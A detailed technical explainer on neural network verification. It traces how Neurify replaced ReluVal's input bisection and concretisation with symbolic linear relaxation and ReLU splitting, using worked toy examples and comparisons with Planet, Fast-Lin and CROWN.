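# From ReluVal to Neurify: replacing input bisection with targeted ReLU splitting in neural network verification

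## Background: verifying a ReLU network by halving its inputs

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region, or finding an input for which it does not. Testing cannot prove this, because the region usually contains infinitely many inputs. ReluVal and Neurify are two verification programs from one group at Columbia University. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. It repeatedly halves the input region until its estimate of the output is tight enough to decide whether the outputs are acceptable. The same five authors presented Neurify within the year, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). Neurify starts with a tighter estimate of the output and splits the problem at single units inside the network instead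 of splitting the input region.

Neurify was much faster than ReluVal in the Neurify paper's own tests. It is harder than the headline figures suggest to determine how much faster it was, which of its two changes caused the speedup, and whether later verifiers kept either change. The answers depend on what ReluVal does and where it gets stuck.

### The problem

Each layer of a feedforward network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. In the networks that ReluVal and Neurify verify, this function is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for input z. A ReLU therefore has two modes, passing its input on unchanged or outputting zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the network computes a linear function of its input, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear.

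A property is a statement that every input in a given set produces an output in a second given set. For ReluVal, the input set is a box, where each input feature has its own interval. A typical property of an image classifier is that the label stays the same as long as an adversary changes no pixel by more than ε.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is large enough to follow both programs by hand. Let x and y each range over [−1, 1], and let

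z1 = 2x + y
z2 = −x − 2y
f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

The property to prove is f ≤ 3.5. Both terms of f are convex, so the maximum is at a corner of the square. The four corners give 3, 3, 2 and 0, so the true maximum is 3 and the property holds with 0.5 to spare. Networks in general are not convex, so a verifier has to reach the same conclusion without relying on the corners.

In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) call a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding really holds. They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Completeness assumes enough time, so in practice a complete verifier can still reach its time limit.

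A sound and complete verifier could try every combination of ReLU modes and solve the linear problem that each leaves behind. With 300 ReLUs there are 2^300 combinations, about 10^90. Many of them cannot occur, but nobody knows a quick general way to rule those out. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that without the ReLUs the task would be a linear program, which means optimising a linear formula under linear constraints, and standard solvers handle that well. The ReLUs make the task NP-hard, so a method with good worst-case running time is unlikely to exist.

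Verifiers therefore compute an approximate output range that is guaranteed to contain the true one. If this larger range satisfies the property, the property holds, but the range can be much too large. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, carries a lowest and a highest value through every operation. Wang and colleagues show its weakness on the function 2x − x with x between 0 and 1. The true range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2], because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values at once. In a neural network, every neuron depends on the same inputs, so this error occurs throughout the network and grows from layer to layer.

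### Bound, split, repeat

An approximation that is too loose for the whole region may be tight enough for parts of it. Branch and bound therefore bounds the problem, splits it if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats on the parts. Bunel and colleagues showed that most complete verifiers of the time, including ReluVal and Neurify, are instances of branch and bound. They differ in how they compute a guaranteed limit on the output over a part (the bounding method), how they divide a part that remains unresolved (the branching rule), and which part they examine next (the search strategy). The verifier proves the property once the bounds establish it on every part, and refutes it as soon as it finds a concrete input that violates it.

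Better bounds and better splits can both reduce the total time verification takes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, a 2022 paper on a later verifier, describes the ideal splitting rule as the one that minimises the total time spent on bounding, and notes that the number of parts examined is often a good proxy for that time. A tighter bound that takes longer to compute is worthwhile only if it leaves few enough parts to examine that the total time falls.

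The experiments on both ReluVal and Neurify use two sets of networks. One set comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A typical property is that if the intruder is distant and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1,500.

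MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a network that classifies them has one input for each of the 784 pixels. The property to verify is usually robustness around a given image, with ε measured in steps of the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The resulting input boxes are narrower than many ACAS Xu boxes, which may cover all approach angles, for instance, but they have 784 dimensions instead of five.

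### How ReluVal bounds a box

ReluVal's answer to the error in 2x − x is to carry formulas instead of numbers. For each neuron it stores a symbolic interval, a pair of linear formulas in the network's inputs that bound the neuron's value from below and above. In the first layer the two formulas coincide, since a first-layer neuron computes exactly one weighted sum of the inputs. From then on, the formulas for a new neuron come from those of the layer before by this rule:

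upper = W₊ · (previous upper) + W₋ · (previous lower) + b
lower = W₊ · (previous lower) + W₋ · (previous upper) + b

W₊ stands for the positive weights, W₋ for the negative ones and b for the constant. Negative weights require swapping the bounds because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper bound into a lower bound. If a neuron's value lies between x and x + 1 and the next layer multiplies it by −2, the result lies between −2x − 2 and −2x.

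When ReluVal needs numeric bounds, it finds the minimum and maximum of a formula over the box. For a linear formula, this takes one pass over the coefficients. ReluVal evaluates the formula at the centre of the box and multiplies each coefficient's absolute value by half the width of the matching side. Adding these products to the centre value gives the maximum, and subtracting them gives the minimum. For 2x + y on the square, the centre value is 0 and the two sides contribute 2 and 1, so the bounds are [−3, 3].

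What happens at a ReLU depends on where its possible inputs lie. Let l be the lowest value of the lower formula and u the highest value of the upper formula.

- If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input on for every point of the box, and both formulas go through unchanged.
- If u ≤ 0, the output is zero throughout, and ReluVal replaces both formulas by 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is overestimated: its input can be negative or positive within the box, and no single linear formula describes the output. ReluVal sets the lower bound to 0 and, as a rule, the upper bound to the constant u.

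The last step, concretisation, replaces a linear formula with a constant bound, which loses the link to the inputs. The one exception, which Liu and colleagues explain more clearly than the original paper, is that the upper formula is kept if its own lowest value on the box is not negative. This can happen only in deeper layers, where the upper and lower formulas differ. In the first hidden layer they are the same, so an overestimated ReLU there always loses its formula.

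The formulas help more when fewer ReLUs fall under the third case. Wang and colleagues give an example in which none do. The inputs x and y range over [4, 6] and [1, 5], two ReLUs receive 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first ReLU's value minus the second's. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0, 22]. Both ReLU inputs are always positive over these ranges, so ReluVal can subtract the formulas to get x + 2y, which gives the exact range, [6, 16]. Without bisecting the inputs, ReluVal can therefore prove that the output is at most 20, while interval arithmetic cannot. Across their evaluation, Wang and colleagues report that the formulas reduce estimation error by 85.67% compared with interval arithmetic.

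In the running example, by contrast, z1 and z2 both range over [−3, 3], so ReluVal overestimates both ReLUs and concretises each output to [0, 3]. Their sum is [0, 6], which is no tighter than the result from plain intervals. The first ReLU reaches 3 only when x and y are both 1, and the second only when both are −1, so the sum can never be 6. ReluVal loses this information when it replaces the formulas with constant bounds. Neurify would keep a sloped formula at this point.

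In exact arithmetic, the resulting symbolic range always contains the true range and always lies within the range that plain intervals give. On a computer, rounding can push a bound to the wrong side of the true value, so ReluVal rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Rounding was a practical concern for Wang and colleagues because Reluplex, the earlier verifier they compared with ReluVal, had reported false counterexamples caused by rounding on two ACAS Xu networks, and they left those two networks out of the comparison on one property.

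### Where ReluVal cuts

When the output range doesn't show whether the property holds, ReluVal first looks for a counterexample by running the actual network on the midpoint of the input box. If the output violates the property, the midpoint is a counterexample and the search can stop. Otherwise ReluVal halves the range of one input feature, a step called input bisection, and checks each half separately with newly computed formulas. It repeats this process on any boxes that are still undecided until none are left or it reaches a preset limit.

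Bunel and colleagues name two advantages of splitting the inputs. It is simple, because only the end points of an interval change and neither half can be empty. It also tightens the bounds at every layer of the network, whereas splitting at a ReLU may not tighten the bounds at earlier layers. In addition, the halves can be checked independently, so ReluVal can run them on different processor cores. Wang and colleagues found the tree of boxes so unbalanced that some cores were idle while a few were still running, so they wrote a scheduler that moves work from the deep branches to free cores.

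The choice of feature rests on an estimate of influence. On its way forward through the network ReluVal records the possible slopes of each ReLU: exactly 1 in the first case above, exactly 0 in the second, anything in [0, 1] in the third. A backward pass then multiplies these slope ranges with the weights and gives, for each input feature, an interval that contains every value the output's gradient can take in the box. The smear score of a feature is the largest absolute value in this interval times the width of the feature's range. It answers a sensible question, namely how far the output could move if this feature alone swept across its range, and ReluVal halves the feature with the highest score. (The pseudocode that Wang and colleagues print uses only the upper end of the gradient interval, which would overlook strongly negative gradients. The formula in their text takes the absolute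 value, and the example below follows the formula.)

ReluVal can use the same gradient intervals to avoid halving some features. If a feature's gradient interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases, so the output's extremes occur at the two ends of the feature's range. ReluVal can then replace the range with its two end points.

In the running example, let g1 and g2 be the slopes of the two ReLUs. The gradient of f is 2g1 − g2 in x and g1 − 2g2 in y. On the full square both slopes can be anything from 0 to 1, so the gradient intervals are [−1, 2] and [−2, 1]. Each side has width 2, both smear scores are 4, and a tie goes to x. The whole run looks like this:

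| x | y | z1 | z2 | Upper bound on f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−3, 3] | [−3, 3] | 6 | halve x |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 3] | [−3, 2] | 5 | halve y |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−3, 1] | [−2, 3] | 4 | halve y |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | [−3, 0] | 3 | proved |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | 4 | halve x |
| [−1, 0] | [0, 1] | [−2, 1] | [−2, 1] | 2 | proved |
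| [−1, 0] | [−1, 0] | [−3, 0] | [0, 3] | 3 | proved |
| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 3 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | [−1, 0] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1.5] | 3.5 | proved |

ReluVal needs four halvings and ends with five boxes, after bounding nine in total. None of the midpoints it tries gives an f above 1, so none suggests a counterexample. Two of the final boxes, those in which x and y have the same sign, are easy because each ReLU stays in one mode there, so ReluVal can keep the formulas and the bound is exact. Most of the effort goes into the quarter where x is positive and y is negative. Both ReLUs are still uncertain there after two halvings, and the bound of 4 is twice the true maximum of 2.

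The last row succeeds with no margin, but the monotonicity shortcut gives it one. In that box z1 is never negative, so g1 is 1 and the gradient in x lies in [1, 2], which means the output rises with x throughout the box. Setting x = 0.5 gives a bound of 2.5 and setting x = 1 gives 3, which leaves a margin of 0.5.

### Convergence and its price

Wang and colleagues prove that enough cutting always brings the estimate as close to the truth as one likes. A ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The interval estimate F has a similar property. There is a constant L such that, for every box X, the estimated range is at most L times as wide as the box:

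w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X).

Now divide the range of every feature into N equal pieces, bound each small box, and take all the output ranges together. The combined range is wider than the true one by at most

2L · w(X) / N.

Each small box has width w(X)/N, so its estimated range has width at most L · w(X)/N. That range contains at least one actual output of the network. Its upper end can therefore exceed the true maximum by at most L · w(X)/N, and its lower end can fall below the true minimum by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 2 in the inequality. This bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Brucker and Stell (2025), in *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, have since proved the inequality for a single real interval in Isabelle, software that checks each step of a proof.

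Liu et al. and Bunel et al. both classify ReluVal as complete. The theorem supports this whenever there is a gap between the true output and the limit. If the maximum equals the limit, the inequality gives no finite N that is sufficient to complete the verification.

The drawback of splitting is the number of boxes it requires. If each of d features is cut into N pieces, covering the whole region takes every combination of pieces, which is N^d boxes. The formula that Wang and colleagues print for the combined range includes only N of these: the box made from the first piece of every feature, the box made from the second piece of every feature, and so on. Those N boxes lie along the diagonal of the region and leave most of it uncovered.

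For the running example, the theorem is very pessimistic. L = 6 is a valid constant, since the ranges of z1 and z2 are each at most three times as wide as the wider side of the box, and f adds them. The overshoot is then at most 12/N, which reaches the available margin of 0.5 at N = 24, or 576 boxes. ReluVal needed only five, because it split only where the bound was still inconclusive and benefited from every ReLU that settled along the way. With five inputs, even a uniform grid could be feasible, since ten pieces per feature make 100,000 boxes and bounding one ACAS Xu box takes little more than a pass through a 300-ReLU network.

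### Results on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that extends the simplex method for linear programs to ReLUs. They ran both on 15 ACAS Xu properties, ten from the Reluplex paper and five of their own. ReluVal settled all 15, while Reluplex ran out of time on four. On the first property, which covers all 45 networks, Reluplex had no answer after more than five days, and ReluVal finished in a little over four hours.

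Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal is 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but it is not obvious how they got this number. They give it as the average in the abstract, but in the evaluation they write that ReluVal "achieves up to 200×" on average, which is a different claim. In their table, the ratio of Reluplex's time to ReluVal's ranges from about 1 (123,420 seconds against 117,243) to 24,580 (2,556 seconds against about 0.1). The mean of the 15 ratios is about 2,300, the median is 107 and the geometric mean is about 120. In total, Reluplex took about 8.5 times as long as ReluVal. These figures are all slight underestimates, because Reluplex did not finish four of the properties and its true times for them are unknown. Even so, 200 is not a reliable figure under any of these averages.

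The spread of the speed-ups is more informative than any average. Two properties that span dozens of networks each, with speed-ups of 1 and 2, account for three quarters of ReluVal's total running time. The speed-ups in the thousands are all for properties of a single network. The speed-ups also depend partly on hardware, because ReluVal spreads its boxes over all available cores (the paper gives both eight and sixteen), while solvers such as Reluplex are hard to run in parallel. The comparison therefore measures two complete systems and does not isolate the value of symbolic intervals.

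For that there is an ablation, in which Wang and colleagues measured what each component saves:

| Component | Reduction in average depth of cutting | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Influence (smear score) | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Symbolic intervals cut the time by a factor of roughly 10,000 compared with plain interval arithmetic. Choosing features by influence rather than in a fixed order cuts it by a factor of about 25, and the monotonicity shortcut saves about a sixth. The savings in time are much larger than the savings in depth because each level of halving can double the number of boxes, so a tree half as deep may have only the square root as many. So even in ReluVal, the quality of the bound mattered far more than the choice of which feature to halve. That ranking may not hold for other networks,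 since an ACAS Xu network has only five features to choose from.

ReluVal also did well at finding violations. Wang and colleagues compared it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method that follows the network's gradient from a starting point towards a misclassified input, on 40 ACAS Xu properties that have counterexamples. ReluVal found a counterexample for all 40. The attack found 24 when it started from 50 random points and 6 when it started from 10. Midpoint sampling is crude, but repeated bisection spreads the midpoints across every part of the region that remains in doubt, including parts that a gradient search can miss entirely.

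Users can also let ReluVal continue after the first counterexample to find which parts of the region are safe. For one network and one property, with the intruder's distance allowed to vary from 400 to 10,000, ReluVal proved that violations occur only at distances above 6,402.36. This is more useful to a designer than a verdict of "insecure" alone. Finding the safe range took little computation here because only one of the five inputs could vary.

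### What happens with 784 inputs

Wang and colleagues also ran what they called preliminary tests of ReluVal on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs each and an accuracy of 98.28%. Out of 1,000 random test images, ReluVal proved 956 robust at ε = 1 and 721 at ε = 2. At larger ε, the share falls quickly towards zero and timeouts become more frequent. They report in their introduction that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images for changes of up to 5. This figure probably pools the same 1,000 images over five values of ε, which would leave about 290 proofs out of 3,000 attempts for ε = 3, 4 and 5 combined.

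Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image just once gives 2^784 boxes, about 10^236. ReluVal avoids building this full grid by cutting one feature at a time and only where it must, but each cut achieves very little. If a first-layer neuron weights all pixels roughly equally, the width of its input range is a sum of 784 similar terms. Halving one pixel's range removes half of one term, or about 0.06% of the total. In an ACAS Xu network with five equally important inputs, the same cut would remove 10%. To halve the width of the MNIST neuron's range, ReluVal has to cut all 784 pixels along every branch of the tree, and each cut doubles the number of boxes on its branch. The smear score can find the pixels that matter most, which helps when a few of them dominate, but no order of cutting helps much when influence is spread thinly over the whole image.

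Bisection therefore probably contributed little to the 956 proofs at ε = 1. When the box is very small, most ReLUs stay in one mode throughout it, so the program can keep their formulas, and the first bound or one soon after it is tight enough. As ε grows, more ReLUs become uncertain, concretisation discards more formulas, and the program has to rely on bisection, the one part of it that cannot handle so many inputs.

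Wang and colleagues, who also developed ReluVal, soon wrote in the Neurify paper that the efficiency of input bisection "decreases drastically" as the number of input dimensions rises. Bunel and colleagues agree about large networks and add two reasons. Some rules for choosing which input to split must try each one in turn, which is slow when there are many. And the inputs are only a small share of the possible places to split, since any uncertain ReLU can be split too. The first reason hardly applies to ReluVal, which computes all its smear scores in one backward pass. The second fits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, better than this MNIST network, which has 784 inputs and 1,024 ReLUs. Bisecting pixels works poorly here mainly because halving one pixel's range leaves nearly every uncertain ReLU uncertain, whereas splitting a ReLU settles at least that one for good.

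## Symbolic linear relaxation: keeping the formula through an uncertain ReLU

ReluVal concretises the output of an overestimated ReLU, whereas Neurify bounds it between two sloped lines. These lines are linear formulas in the network's inputs, so Neurify can pass them to the next layer. Wang and colleagues call this symbolic linear relaxation (SLR).

### The two lines

Let z be the input of an overestimated ReLU, and let l and u be its lowest and highest values, so that l < 0 < u. SLR bounds the output by

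lower line: u/(u − l) · z
upper line: u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it never rises above this line. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. Since the slope is between 0 and 1, the lower line is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive, so it never rises above the ReLU.

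The slope u/(u − l) is the fraction of the ReLU's input range that is positive, and the relaxation multiplies every coefficient in the formula by it. Each coefficient keeps three quarters of its value when l = −1 and u = 3, but only a quarter when l = −3 and u = 1. On a conference poster about Neurify, Wang and colleagues accurately label ReluVal's method "dependencies ignored" and their new one "partial dependencies".

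In the running example, z1 = 2x + y and z2 = −x − 2y both range over [−3, 3], so both slopes are 1/2 and each ReLU's output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1.5. Adding the two gives

(z1 + z2)/2 ≤ f ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 3.

Since z1 + z2 = x − y, much of the two formulas cancels. Over the whole square, the lower formula is at least −1 and the upper formula is at most 4. SLR's range for f is therefore [−1, 4], compared with ReluVal's [0, 6] and the true range of [0, 3]. SLR overestimates the maximum by 1 instead of 3, but its upper bound is still above the limit of 3.5, so the property remains unproved.

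One halving of x is enough to finish the proof:

| x | y | z1 | z2 | Upper formula for f | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−3, 3] | [−3, 3] | 0.5x − 0.5y + 3 | 4 |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 3] | [−3, 2] | 1.1x − 0.05y + 1.95 | 3.1 |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−3, 1] | [−2, 3] | −0.1x − 0.95y + 1.95 | 3 |

ReluVal needed four halvings and bounded nine boxes. Replacing concretisation with the new lines reduces this to one halving and three boxes. Neurify would split a ReLU at this point instead of an input, but the table still uses input halving, so it shows only the effect of the better bound.

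The lower end of the range got worse, from 0 to −1. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, the set SLR produces is not a subset of ReluVal's, because the lower line drops below zero for negative z and a ReLU's output never does. This doesn't affect the property f ≤ 3.5, since f adds its two ReLUs and its upper bound uses only their upper lines. But where a later layer gives a ReLU a negative weight, the upper bound subtracts that ReLU's lower line, so a poor lower line loosens the upper bound.

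### The largest error on one ReLU

For z ≤ 0 the ReLU outputs 0, so the gap between it and the upper line is u/(u − l) · (z − l), which grows as z rises. For z ≥ 0 the gap is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks to nothing at z = u. The gap is therefore largest at z = 0, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

The lower line, by contrast, touches the ReLU at z = 0, and the gap widens in both directions until it reaches the same value, −ul/(u − l), at both ends of the range.

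ReluVal's constants can be wrong by as much as u, since the upper one is u too high whenever z is negative and the lower one is u too low at z = u. SLR's largest error is u|l|/(u + |l|), which is always smaller than both u and |l|. How much this helps depends on where the range lies. For l = −3 and u = 3, the largest error falls from 3 to 1.5. For a ReLU that is almost always on, with l = −0.1 and u = 3, it falls from 3 to just under 0.1. For one that is almost always off, with l = −3 and u = 0.1, it falls only from 0.1 to 0.097.

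Wang and colleagues prove that no other line has a smaller largest error, on either side. Both halves of the proof use the fact that a line's height at z = 0 is a weighted average of its heights at the two ends:

height at 0 = (u · height at l + |l| · height at u) / (u + |l|).

A valid upper line must have height at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. Its height at z = 0 is therefore at least u|l|/(u + |l|) = −ul/(u − l). The ReLU outputs 0 there, so all of that height is error.

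For a lower line, let m1 and m2 be the errors at z = l and z = u, so that the heights there are −m1 and u − m2. The line may not rise above 0 at z = 0, and putting the two heights into the formula gives

u · m1 + |l| · m2 ≥ u · |l|.

Dividing by u + |l| turns the left side into a weighted average of m1 and m2. This average is at least −ul/(u − l), so the larger of the two errors must be too. In both halves only one line reaches the minimum, and it is Neurify's. (The published proof argues by contradiction and drops a term from one inequality, but the next step is correct again and the result stands.)

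### When the lower and upper formulas differ

So far z has had a single exact formula, which is the case only up to and including the first layer with an overestimated ReLU. In later layers, a neuron's input has a lower formula and an upper formula, each with its own range.

Neurify's paper recommends relaxing the lower and upper formulas separately, each with a slope based on its own range. This is valid because a ReLU never decreases, so if z is at least as large as its lower formula, ReLU(z) is at least as large as the ReLU of that formula. A simpler method takes l from the lower formula and u from the upper one and uses a single slope for both, but its error can be larger. Suppose the lower formula ranges over [−4, 2] and the upper over [−1, 5]. A single slope based on [−4, 5] gives a largest error of 20/9 (about 2.2), while separate slopes give 8/6 (about 1.3) for the lower line and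 5/6 (about 0.8) for the upper.

There are four combinations, depending on whether each formula crosses zero:

| Lower formula | Upper formula | New lower bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| never positive | crosses zero | 0 | sloped line |
| never positive | never negative | 0 | upper formula unchanged |
| crosses zero | crosses zero | sloped line | sloped line |
| crosses zero | never negative | sloped line | upper formula unchanged |

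Wang and colleagues swap the conditions for the second and third of these four cases. Their fourth case repeats the condition printed for the second, when it should require the upper formula to stay positive. An implementation that followed the printed version would be unsound, because its second case leaves the upper formula unchanged even where that formula can be negative, and so puts an upper bound below zero on an output that is never negative. The sentence after the formula describes the third case correctly, so these are evidently misprints, not errors in the method. Liu and colleagues give a cleaner version with one rule for each formula. The formula stays unchanged if it is never negative, becomes 0 if it is never positive, and is replaced by the sloped line otherwise. Combining their two rules gives the table above.

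The code that Wang and colleagues released seems to work differently from the method in their paper. Brix and Noll (2020), who rewrote part of Neurify's code for their verifier *Debona*, report that Neurify keeps the lower and upper formulas parallel, differing only by a constant, and uses the single slope from the widest range. This makes the bounds somewhat looser at each ReLU but has an advantage that the Neurify paper does not mention.

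Suppose a ReLU's output a lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1.5, and a later neuron receives a by one path and −a/2 by another. If the program bounds the two paths separately, it gets the upper bound by subtracting half the lower line from the upper line, and the lower bound by subtracting half the upper line from the lower line. The result lies between z/4 − 0.75 and z/4 + 1.5, a gap of 2.25. If the program first simplifies a − a/2 to a/2, the gap is only 0.75. According to Brix and Noll, Neurify combines the paths first, during a single forward pass. Their own program uses separate slopes for the upper and lower lines, so it cannot do this efficiently and has to trace every neuron back to the inputs. The computation needed for bounding then grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

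### The triangle and Fast-Lin

Neither line was new on its own. The upper one comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, which describes a verifier called Planet. Ehlers bounds the output d of an overestimated ReLU by three constraints:

d ≥ 0
d ≥ z
d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. SLR keeps the top side of the triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a single line, which turns the region into a parallelogram with twice the area.

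Keeping both lower sides is tighter, but the bound is then no longer a single formula that a program can pass from layer to layer, and computing the output range requires a linear program. On the running example, the triangle gives [0, 4], which removes the spurious −1 and leaves the upper bound unchanged.

Ehlers's verifier, Planet, starts by computing l and u with plain interval arithmetic. Wang and colleagues criticise it because this makes the triangles too large, but their criticism describes only the first step. Planet then minimises and maximises the value of every node with a linear program, uses the results to draw smaller triangles, and can repeat the process. It can also tighten the bounds further by including the property under test among the constraints. However, Planet must solve two linear programs per node in every round, whereas SLR needs only multiplications and additions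 to bound a box.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, present a method called Fast-Lin that uses the same two lines as Neurify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge it as concurrent work. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed, since the upper and lower formulas then share their coefficients. They note that Wong and Kolter had arrived at the same procedure through linear programming theory. Fast-Lin computes how far an input can change before the proof of robustness fails. It does no splitting, so it leaves a case undecided when its bound is too loose.

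Experiments with Fast-Lin show roughly how much a verifier loses by not using the full triangle. On an MNIST network with a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs and pixel values from 0 to 1, Fast-Lin certified the network against changes of up to 0.0308 per pixel on average, while a method based on linear programs certified 0.0339. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image and the linear programs took 20.8. On the larger networks, Fast-Lin usually certified about 10% less and was at least 33 times as fast. For a verifier that has to compute thousands of bounds, that speed matters much more than the lost precision.

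Even the triangle is often too loose. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the triangle-type relaxation exactly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The exact solution closed little of the wide gap between what the relaxation could prove and what a standard attack could break, so better lines within the triangle cannot replace splitting.

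*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a way past this limit that still relaxes one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a ReLU using z alone, without accounting for how z depends on the neuron's inputs. In the running example, the upper line for the first ReLU gives 2 at the corner x = 1, y = −1, where the ReLU outputs 1. An upper surface over x and y could match the ReLU at all four corners of the square, and using the tightest such surfaces for both ReLUs would give a bound on f of exactly 3 without any halving.

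### Which lower line is best?

Wang and colleagues call their relaxation "the tightest achievable" because it minimizes the maximum distance from the true value. No valid upper line goes below the chord anywhere in the range, so the chord is the tightest upper line by any measure. For the lower line, every a · z with a between 0 and 1 is valid, but a steeper line is tighter for positive z and looser for negative z, so which one is tightest depends on the measure.

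Brix and Noll argue for adding the errors at the two ends of the range instead of minimising the larger one. For the line a · z the sum is

−al + (u − au) = u − a(l + u).

This is linear in a, so the best slope is always one of the extremes. If l + u ≥ 0, the lower line should be z, and otherwise it should be 0. Brix and Noll call this zero bounding. With l = −1 and u = 3, Neurify's line has an error of 0.75 at each end, or 1.5 in total. The line z has an error of 1 at the lower end and none at the upper, so its largest error is greater than Neurify's but its total error is smaller.

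Zhang, Weng and colleagues had already used the same rule in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, a successor to Fast-Lin that allows the lower line its own slope. They set this slope to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. For a slope a, that area is half of (1 − a)u² + al². Like Brix and Noll's sum, it is linear in a, and the minimising slope switches at the same point. According to Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022), the verifier DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) also follows this rule. Kern and colleagues combine the rule with the separate treatment of lower and upper formulas, which they credit to Wang and colleagues.

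None of these rules is best for every network. Take two variations on the running example:

g = ReLU(2x + y) − ReLU(−x − 2y)
h = ReLU(2x + y) − ReLU(x + 2y)

Every ReLU input here ranges over [−3, 3]. The upper bound on each function uses the chord for the first ReLU and subtracts the lower line for the second:

| Lower line for the second ReLU | Upper bound on g | Upper bound on h |
|---|---|---|
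| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| z/4 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| z/2 (Neurify) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| z (CROWN, DeepPoly, Debona) | 6 | 3 |
| True maximum | 3 | 1.5 |

For g, the constant 0 gives the exact answer, and each increase in slope makes the bound worse. For h, Neurify's line gives a better bound than either extreme, and a slope of 1/4 improves it further, matching the full triangle. Because l and u are the same in both columns, a rule based only on them must choose the same slope for g and h, so it cannot choose the best one for both. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, so some later tools search for it by optimisation.

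(With u = |l|, these ReLUs are exactly where the CROWN rule switches. Both the summed error and the area are then the same for every slope, and the choice of z over 0 is only a convention for ties.)

On trained networks, the adaptive rule does better on average than Neurify's line. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on the same networks, images and attack targets. CROWN's certified distances were 19% to 21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The comparison mostly isolates the effect of the lower line, because both methods use the same formula for the upper line. CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long because, unlike Fast-Lin, it cannot share coefficients between the lower and upper formulas. Brix and Noll likewise found narrower output ranges than Neurify's on all seven networks where they compared the two.

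### From tighter lines to shorter running times

These proofs bound the error at one ReLU, not the running time. On a box, SLR takes little more computation per part than concretisation, because both methods make one pass through the network and SLR only adds a scaling step at each overestimated ReLU. Any large speedup therefore has to come from examining fewer parts, which no theorem guarantees.

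The function g is a counterexample. ReluVal concretises both ReLUs to [0, 3] and subtracts, which gives the exact range, [−3, 3], so it proves g ≤ 3.5 without splitting. SLR gives [−4.5, 4.5] and has to split to prove the same bound. A verifier could avoid this problem with little extra computation by computing both ranges and keeping the tighter bound at each end, since the true range lies inside both. Cases like g are presumably uncommon in trained networks, since Wang and colleagues report that SLR removes on average 59.64% more overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. That figure could be different on other networks.

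Wang and colleagues also write that the error in the final output is "exponential to the error introduced at each node", and refer to a proof in their appendix that isn't there. The claim is wrong as worded. If the slopes in later layers stay the same, doubling the error at one ReLU doubles its contribution to the output error. The factor by which later layers multiply that error can grow exponentially with the number of layers, because each layer applies its own weights. This still supports their practical conclusion that tight bounds matter most in the early layers. Early bounds also determine l and u for the later ReLUs, so tightening them may show that some of those ReLUs are always active or always inactive.

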